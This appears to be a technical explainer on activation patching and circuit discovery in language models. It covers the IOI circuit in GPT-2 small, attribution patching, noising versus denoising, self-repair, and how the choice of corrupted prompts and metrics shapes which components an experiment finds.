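Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". On such prompts, the model gave the indirect object (Mary) a higher logit than the subject (John) 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

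The corrupted prompts kept the grammar of the original sentence but used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Charlie gave a bottle of milk to". If the corrupted prompt had been "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a bottle of milk to", a head that only signals the position of a repeated name would have had much the same output in both runs, and patching it would have shown little effect.

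The researchers worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for the heads that feed the ones they had already found. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. Path patching can target the query, key and value inputs separately.

| Path they patched | Heads they found | Role |
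|---|---|---|
| Head → logits | 3 name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Head → logits | 2 negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Head → name movers' queries | 4 S-inhibition heads | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Head → S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 3 duplicate token heads and 4 induction heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has already appeared, and where |
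| Head → induction heads' keys | 2 previous token heads | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Head → logits, with the name movers ablated | 8 backup name movers | Mostly copy names when the main name movers are disabled |

These 26 heads, out of 144, make up the proposed circuit. The researchers found the backup heads after they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

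Patching can locate a head, but establishing what the head does requires other evidence. Wang et al. calculated from the weights what each name mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Patching whole heads misses much of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and looked for heads whose effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers, perhaps partly because later heads compensated for the patch. When Wang and colleagues patched paths to the logits, they avoided this compensation by holding all other heads at their clean values.

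Whole-head patching is still useful for finding out what information a known group of heads carries. Wang et al. suspected that the S-inhibition heads send two signals about the repeated name, namely which name it is and where it first appeared. They separated the signals by taking the heads' outputs from different prompts. In "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the repeated name is still John, but its first appearance has moved. Using random names in the original pattern instead keeps the position and makes the name uninformative. These are the logit differences between "Mary" and "John" after patching all four S-inhibition heads:

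| Signal about the name | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping the position alone made the model prefer "John", while swapping the name alone only halved its preference for "Mary". The researchers fit all six results reasonably well by adding an effect of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name. An experiment with only one kind of corrupted prompt would have given a single number for these heads, which would have depended on which signal the prompt changed.

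If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as the circuit implies, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Wang et al. inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. Inserting an extra mention of John instead gave 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit.

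The account leaves out the MLPs. The model could do without most of them individually, but it failed at the task when the researchers ablated all MLPs after the first layer.

The task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails. Because the circuit is now so well known, it is a doubtful test of whether an AI system can discover circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and cites published work on them, wrongly crediting it to Anthropic.

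### Estimating patches from gradients

Each patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but it has 9,504 pairs of a head and another head in a later layer, and each pair has three possible connections because the later head has a query, a key and a value. Larger models have far more. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from gradients. For corrupted activations copied into a clean run, the estimate is

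patched output − clean output ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient comes from the clean run. When the activation is a list of numbers, one multiplies each change by its gradient and adds the products. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same idea to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and reported better results than existing automated methods.

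The approximation assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the clean activation to the corrupted one. It fails where the output has levelled off, as in the earlier example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, attribution patching estimates no effect, although patching lowers the output by 1. The corrupted run's gradient is 1, so using it instead gives an estimated fall of 2, twice the true fall.

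Attention often levels off in this way. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with scores of 5 and 0, so the softmax gives the first token 99.3% of its attention. If the corrupted prompt reverses the scores, that share falls to 0.7%, a drop of 98.7 percentage points. The gradient at the clean scores predicts a drop of only 6.6 points. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) therefore recomputes the softmax with the patched scores instead of approximating it. It also leaves out parts of the gradient during the backward pass, which makes it easier to detect components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

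A more general remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does between a baseline input and the actual one. This gives the true effect for the levelled-off function. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Hanna and colleagues with applying this to edges to find more faithful circuits. Each point requires extra computation.

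*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tries to use that extra computation only where it is needed. It estimates the effects of all heads with attribution patching, flags doubtful estimates with a reliability score, and corrects those with a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes. For instance, if the output is a² and a goes from 3 to 1, the output falls by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the first estimate is a fall of 12. The second-order term reduces that by 4, giving the exact answer. The term would not help with the levelled-off function, because at x = 2 the gradient is zero and isn't changing.

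### Larger models

Circuits don't always carry over fully to larger models or harder prompts. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affect the logits in the IOI task, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name. Africa found 12 heads in GPT-2 small that chose the right verb form after a singular name with 65% accuracy, close to the full model's 70%. For plural subjects, even an expanded circuit of 23 heads reached only 53%, compared with 88% for the full model. Africa warns against drawing strong conclusions from such failures, since the search added heads one by one and could have missed heads that help only in combination.

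In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) patched Llama-3.1-8B with activations from prompts that differed in one fact, such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". They patched a quarter of the layers at a time so that the output would change often enough. They trained language models to predict whether a patch would change the output and what the new output would be. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict the effects of patches to its own activations better than other models did. A model trained this way could replace many forward passes, but its predictions concern the kinds of prompt pairs the researchers chose for its training.

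## Does it matter which run is patched into which?

Noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run, shows whether a component's clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run, shows whether that value is enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither result implies the other. Taking the battery out of a working car stops it from starting, but replacing a dead battery doesn't start a car that also has no fuel.

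### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components, A, B and C. Only C feeds the output. Here 1 stands for a component's clean value and 0 for its corrupted value. In the first circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1.

| A | B | C = A AND B | How to produce this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean run |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Noise A in the clean run, or denoise B in the corrupted run |
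| 1 | 0 | 0 | Noise B in the clean run, or denoise A in the corrupted run |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run |

Noising A and denoising B lead to the same state, but the experimenter compares it with a different run in each case. After noising, she compares C = 0 with the clean run's C = 1, so A and B both appear to matter. After denoising, she compares C = 0 with the corrupted run's C = 0, so neither appears to matter. Patching C changes the output in both directions, so noising identifies all three components and denoising identifies only C.

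In the second circuit, C is 1 if either A or B is 1.

| A | B | C = A OR B | How to produce this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean run |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Noise A in the clean run, or denoise B in the corrupted run |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Noise B in the clean run, or denoise A in the corrupted run |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run |

Noising A or B alone leaves C at 1, so neither appears to matter, but denoising either one raises C from 0 to 1. Denoising therefore finds all three components, while noising finds only C.

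Writing C(a, b) for the value of C when A = a and B = b, the two effects of A are

noising effect = C(1, 1) − C(0, 1)

denoising effect = C(1, 0) − C(0, 0)

A's effect in the run where B is 1, minus its effect in the run where B is 0, is the interaction between A and B, as in mediation analysis. It is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 if C is A + B. The two patching directions give A the same effect only when there is no interaction.

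### Why a late component can restore everything

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1 reads that position and raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. Among these four, denoising restores it only at the neuron. The neuron's stored activation comes from the clean run, so it already reflects the head's output and everything else upstream. Denoising the head restores the information about "Nobel", but the neuron's input still includes a random word in place of "Peace". If the corrupted prompt replaced only "Nobel" and kept "Peace", denoising the head would be enough.

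A large denoising effect in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the computation happens there. The same caution applies to Meng and colleagues' tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, because restoring the residual stream at layer 15 also restores whatever earlier layers wrote at that position.

Denoising and noising also differ in path patching. Denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, restores the completion. To preserve the completion while noising everything else, the experimenter has to leave those two connections clean, along with the one from the head to the neuron.

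### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces such problems to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause. One standard objection to this theory is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so its breaking depends on neither.

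A network can do this with a single ReLU:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

If A and B are both 1, y is 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves y at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses this as an example of an OR gate. The researchers built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads formed such a gate, and none of the three circuit-discovery methods they tested found both heads.

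Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component still makes a measurable difference. But some kinds of information may be more redundant than others. If so, a search that misses redundant causes would be biased as well as incomplete.

Counterfactual dependence can also fail to carry over along a chain. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Her survival depends on her ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder. Yet her survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because she would have lived without it. The network version is

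B = A, y = 1 − ReLU(A − B)

where A is the boulder, B is the ducking and y is survival. With A = 1, B and y are also 1. Setting B to 0 lowers y to 0, and setting A to 0 lowers B to 0. But when A is 0, y is still 1, since there is no longer anything to duck. A search that patches A and looks only at the output would discard it, although A is the only reason that B is active. Patching just the connection from A to B would lower y to 0 and reveal the link.

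Mueller, citing Joseph Halpern, says dependence carries over if A can set B to each of its possible values and every route from A to y passes through B. The example fails the second condition because A also reaches y directly. Most neurons and heads have many routes around them, so Mueller expects both conditions to hold mainly for large units such as the whole residual stream, which are hard to interpret.

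Mueller illustrates the drawback with Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier work had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, in which a feature in layer 3 promoted the next number, but the circuit did not explain what activated this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the output to explain. He found a chain from detectors of single numbers in layer 0, through detectors of number sequences in layer 1, to detectors of increasing sequences in layer 2. He also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts used more than how the model counts.

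Mueller therefore recommends keeping at least some components that affect other parts of a circuit without measurably affecting the output. An edge should count as evidence only about the two components it joins. To find redundant causes, he suggests activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones, and searching over sets of components. Testing every set is infeasible, so the search would have to be greedy, adding one component at a time. He also calls for more varied prompts, and for toy models with built-in redundancy for testing methods.

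### Backup components

The best-documented redundancy in language models is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a main component and its backup as an OR gate, since either can produce the behaviour. The comparison works for noising but only partly for denoising, as a small network shows. Let x be the input, A the main component and K a backup that makes up 70% of whatever A fails to deliver:

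A = x, K = 0.7 × ReLU(x − A), y = A + K

| Run | A | K | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (x = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, A noised | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clean, K noised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, both noised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted (x = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, K denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising A lowers y by only 0.3, although A produces the whole output in the clean run. Neither noising nor denoising finds K, because K is inactive in both runs and patching it changes nothing. In an ordinary OR gate, both inputs are active in the clean run, so denoising finds both.

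*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) points out that measurements of single components in the intact model may not distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method requires the researcher to supply the main components first, then measures the effect of ablating each candidate with those components present and again with them removed. In the example, ablating K does not change y when A is present but lowers it by 0.7 when A is removed, which identifies K as A's backup.

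### How much do models compensate?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the fall in the predicted token's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that logit without going through later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, though it should have fallen by at least that much because later layers also lose an input.

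When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

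In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

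Some of this compensation involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Ablating a head often makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after ablation, and no other component responds, then

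change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the drop in the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider this figure a rough indication.

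Another mechanism is the loss of suppression. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% self-repair, but no component has taken over the head's function. Both kinds of response occur in the IOI circuit. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), ablating the name movers makes backup heads attend more to the correct name and copy it, while negative heads attend less to it and so suppress it less.

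The known cases may not be representative. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that researchers have found compensating components only in late layers because the usual way of measuring them gets less accurate farther from the output.

### What self-repair does to importance scores

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and an ablation effect of 0.2, both are correct measures of its importance. The head contributes 0.5 when later components are held fixed, and the model loses 0.2 when the head is removed and those components respond. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that compensate for its loss. The two measurements can't answer this question, because each compares the intact model with a different alternative.

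Self-repair can also change the ranking of components. A component with a direct effect of 1 and 70% compensation has an ablation score of 0.3, which puts it below an uncompensated component with an effect of 0.4. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable when searching for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Even a large proportional reduction leaves those components visible, and only borderline cases change. This argument is weaker on narrow tasks, where compensation can be nearly complete, as it was for the name movers in the IOI task.

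### Disagreement without self-repair

Patching and ablation can disagree even if no component compensates for another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score. Each component i adds an amount cᵢ(x) to the score on input x. Patching copies one component's contribution from a donor input to a receiver input. Ablation here means deleting the contribution by editing the model's weights, so its baseline is zero rather than a corrupted run. The changes in the receiver's score are

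patching: cᵢ(donor) − cᵢ(receiver)

ablation: −cᵢ(receiver)

Neither quantity limits the other. A component that contributes −5 on both inputs has no patching effect, but deleting it raises the score by 5. For the opposite case, Khemais constructs a network in which patching any one component changes the answer but deleting any one does not. With two components it looks like this:

| Run | First component | Second component | Score | Answer |
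|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 | 1 | 2 | Positive |
| Receiver | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Negative |
| Receiver, first component patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Positive |
| Receiver, first component deleted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Negative |

Patching one component is sufficient to change the receiver's answer, but neither component is necessary for the positive answer. Noising the second component in the donor's run also produces the third row, so the donor's answer stays positive. The components add up in the score but form an OR gate in the answer. If a positive answer required a score above 1, the same components would form an AND gate. Which gate an experimenter finds can therefore depend on the threshold she sets for success.

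The theorem assumes that contributions add up, that deleting one leaves everything else unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of their sum. Self-repair violates the second assumption. Khemais tested the predictions on small transformers that he trained to look up values in a list of pairs. In one of them, patching the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs, but ablating the weights behind it still left 57% of answers correct. The idealised model's predictions of ablation effects were also less accurate where components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 ablations. These are small networks on an artificial task, so the results show that the disagreement can occur in a trained model but not how common it is.

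### Using both directions to separate the gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the differences between noising and denoising results to classify edges. They run a circuit search in each direction. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, and to an OR gate if only denoising does. Edges that both searches find are additive, and the researchers call these ADDER gates.

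A noising search that removes edges one at a time keeps just one input of an OR gate. Removing the first input does no harm, but the output then depends on the second. Which input is kept depends on the order of the search, so repeated searches can return different circuits. Chen and colleagues added denoising to three existing search methods and tested them with GPT-2 small on IOI, completing a range of years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), and grammatical agreement.

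Removing the combined circuits from the model harmed its performance more than removing circuits with the same number of edges found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuits left fewer backup routes behind. They also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of differences between two circuits fell by about 22 with ACDC, which tests edges one by one, and by about 90 with Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. It fell by only about 5 with a gradient-based method that had varied less to begin with. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from noising alone, which the researchers admit makes their practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

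In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined edges from components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined edges from components with different functions. This fits the idea that the edges of an OR gate are interchangeable routes. Chen and colleagues also removed one or two edges from each gate. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, but this is nearly true by definition, since noising had missed those edges. The result for AND gates is more informative. Removing a second edge did little further damage, as one would expect if removing the first had already disabled the gate.

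The classification depends on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some additive edges will appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. The researchers therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, but this may not be the right balance. The method may also miss backups like K, because patching them transfers nothing in either direction.

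*CLUE* (2025) applies the same classification to unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. It treats additive edges as OR gates in the circuit for what the model should forget, and as AND gates in the circuit for what it should retain. Both choices are cautious, since disabling an OR gate means removing all its inputs and preserving an AND gate means keeping all of them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the classification to study how further training changes a model's circuits.

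## Which corrupted prompt should be compared with the clean one?

Patching can find only what differs between the two prompts, even if the model relies heavily on what they share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that detect a political leader or make the model answer with a country.

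### Variations on one sentence

A corrupted prompt can change or keep several properties of the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table shows only the names, in order. It follows a list by Heimersheim and Nanda, except for the fourth corrupted prompt, which Wang and colleagues used to separate a name's position from its identity.

| Names in the prompt | Correct answer | What patching can trace |
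|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … John (clean) | Mary | – |
| Alice, Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John, Mary … Mary | John | The answer's name and its position |
| Mary, John … Mary | John | The answer's name but not its position |
| Mary, John … John | Mary | The answer's position but not its name |
| John, Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated at all |
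| Alice, Bob … Charlie | None | Everything the task depends on |

The correct answer is "John" in both the second and third corrupted prompts. Patching a head that signals that the answer is the second name would have an effect with the second prompt, where the answer comes first. With the third, the head's signal would be the same as in the clean run, so patching it would have no effect.

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corrupted prompt can determine which heads an experiment detects. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they missed two of the three name movers. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and left the second "John" alone, they found all three name movers and both negative name movers, using the logit difference. They found no other heads, so this time they missed all the S-inhibition heads.

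The second result shows that a difference between the prompts is necessary but not sufficient for patching to detect a component. The new corrupted prompt repeats no name, so the S-inhibition heads should behave differently on it. But these heads only steer the name movers' attention, and the prompt doesn't contain "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Restoring the S-inhibition heads alone therefore can't restore the answer, which is probably why denoising missed them.

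### Letters and answers in multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice option has a text and a letter, and a corrupted prompt can move either. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied questions such as what colour a white object is, with "(A) white" and "(B) grey" among the options. Swapping the letters gives "(B) white" and "(A) grey", while swapping the texts gives "(A) grey" and "(B) white". Both swaps change the correct answer from A to B.

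The researchers took the residual stream at the line break after an option in the clean run and copied it into the corrupted run. Because the swap had put the option texts under different letters, they had to choose whether to copy it to the option with the same text or the one with the same letter. Each score is the share of the clean answer's logit that the patch restored, where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run.

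| Copied to the option with | Llama-3.2-3B, letters swapped | Llama-3.2-3B, texts swapped | Qwen3-8B, letters swapped | Qwen3-8B, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

In Llama, copying by letter worked almost perfectly with one kind of corrupted prompt and hardly at all with the other. In Qwen, it worked better with the kind that failed in Llama. An experimenter who used only one kind could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how either model stores its options.

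Wong and colleagues also copied only the part of the residual stream along the direction a linear probe uses to tell whether an option is correct. This restored 38% to 87% of the logit when they matched options by letter. When they matched options by text, the score was close to zero in three of four cases and −0.28 in the fourth. They take this as evidence of a signal tied to the letter.

A simpler explanation for the scores near zero is that "white" is the correct option in both prompts, so a signal meaning "this option is correct" should have nearly the same value after "white" in both runs. Copying the signal to the same text then changes nothing, whereas copying it to the same letter marks a wrong option as correct. This should change the answer if the copy is made where the model stores the signal.

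### Noise or another prompt?

Zhang and Nanda compared symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, with the random noise that Meng and colleagues had used. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts and used each prompt once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one. In GPT-2 XL, they then restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

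With noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, but with replacement that peak was barely visible. The peak was two to five times higher under noise, depending on how many layers Zhang and Nanda restored together. Restoring several layers at once, as Meng et al. had done, also made the peak sharper. Under noise, single layers showed only a weak peak, and the peak for a group of layers was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a narrow range of layers therefore depends on two choices in the original experiment, using noise and restoring several layers at once. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak under noise is an illusion.

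The two methods also gave different results on the IOI task. Zhang and Nanda either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to its embedding, and tested one head at a time on 500 prompts. Noise and replacement identified different sets of heads on every metric tested, although all the heads belonged to the known circuit. Noise also gave a negative score to a head in the first layer that helps the model detect the repeated name.

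They attribute this to noise putting the model off-distribution, since such embeddings never occurred in training. The head in the first layer normally attends from the second "John" to the first, but it largely stopped doing so under noise. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. Replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names' roles, while noise left 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John".

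Name movers can divide their attention between the names simply because the model lacks information about which one the sentence repeats, so divided attention is not in itself a malfunction. An ordinary prompt like "John, Mary … Alice" might have the same effect. A further test by Zhang and Nanda provides better evidence of a malfunction. When they restored the values that the S-inhibition heads take in the clean run, the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. The restored heads should have supplied the missing information in both cases, so noise had probably disturbed something else as well. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

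Replacement also gave cleaner results when GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years such as "from the year 1745 to the year 17". The resulting heads agreed better with those in earlier studies, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because those studies also corrupted their prompts by changing the first year to end in "01". In a small model that completes Python documentation, noise again produced a less tidy list of heads. Two heads appeared under both corruptions and all three metrics, which suggests that the strongest components are less sensitive to these choices.

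Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. When Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-J on addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers with other random numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. So we can't assume that a sharp peak comes from noise, or correct for noise by a fixed factor.

### Probability, logit difference or KL divergence?

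The prompt "The Colosseum is in" makes "Rome" the natural foil for "Paris", but adding noise to "Eiffel Tower" doesn't suggest any particular foil. Zhang and Nanda used "Rome" in both cases to make the comparison fair. With noise alone, the choice of foil would be as open as it is when explaining a prediction by the words of the prompt.

Two other common metrics need no foil. One is the probability of the correct answer. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output distribution p is from the clean run's:

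KL divergence = the sum over all tokens v of p_clean(v) × log[p_clean(v) / p(v)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, so a denoising patch scores well if it lowers the divergence.

Measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer, because probability can't fall below zero. On IOI prompts with the second name replaced, the corrupted run gave "Mary" a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold, two standard deviations from the mean, required a fall of 0.027 in this case. One of the two negative name movers lowered the probability by only 0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the corrupted run gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.0005, and both negative heads went undetected. Measuring the logit difference still revealed both.

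The metric can also change which words seem to matter. For the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, and emphasised the last subject token. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total.

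Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements by noting that components add to the residual stream. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but how much this changes the probability depends on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to only 1.5%, but one of 15% to 57%. Dividing by the corrupted run's probability distorts the metric further. Zhang and Nanda found that an earlier study's metric for arithmetic did this and produced extremely pronounced peaks, because replacement had made the denominator tiny.

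The logit difference rises when the correct answer's logit goes up, but also when the foil's goes down. Because the foil usually has the higher logit in a corrupted run, a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial recovery. If the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that makes all the logits equal gets a normalised score of 0.5 without restoring any information. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

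They also recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most if the metrics disagree. Accuracy is a poor choice for a search because it detects only the component that pushes the answer over the threshold and misses others that contributed as much. It is better suited to testing a finished circuit. KL divergence measures every change to the output, helpful or harmful, including changes unrelated to the task.

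### Does another contrast reveal the same mechanism?

Two studies from 2026 deliberately varied the contrast and reached different conclusions. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) adds vectors to a model's residual stream to steer it away from an unwanted behaviour. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features, each with its own direction. The method links features in different layers if they are active on the same text and have similar directions. It keeps the links that occur more often on prompts that show the behaviour than on contrast prompts, then averages the directions of the linked features in each layer to get the steering vectors.

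They tested how much the contrast prompts mattered by changing only those and keeping the target prompts the same. The two tasks were to make Gemma-2-2B's text less toxic and to reduce sycophancy, which here means choosing the answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion. In the table, edge overlap is the number of links a circuit shares with the original, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. Similarity is the cosine between the steering vectors, and reduction is how much the unwanted behaviour's average score fell.

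| Task | Contrast prompts | Edge overlap | Similarity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | New sample of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
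| Sycophancy | Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy | General web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, web text produced an almost entirely different circuit but a fairly similar vector, which still reduced toxicity. Averaging explains part of this, because different features can have similar directions. For sycophancy, the unrelated texts didn't work at all. Saadatinia and colleagues point out that the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, so a contrast with ordinary prose can't separate sycophancy from the question format. This doesn't explain why the reduction fell from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 they treat as noise elsewhere, with a new sample of the same kind of prompts. When they redrew both the target and the contrast prompts at random, the reduction was 0.073.

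In the second study, the results depended much less on the contrast. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examined how protein models fill in a missing amino acid when the same segment appears twice in the sequence. The model can find the answer in the other copy, so the researchers corrupted that copy. They compared four methods in ESM-3: replacing each amino acid with the one that most readily replaces it in evolution, replacing half of them with the least likely substitutes, shuffling the segment, and masking it.

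The first method gave the smallest circuits for a given level of faithfulness. Those circuits were largely contained in the ones the other methods found, and circuits found with one kind of corruption were about as faithful when tested with another. For segments whose two copies differed slightly, 83% of the important neurons found with the first method were also found after shuffling. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects a circuit's size more than its mechanism.

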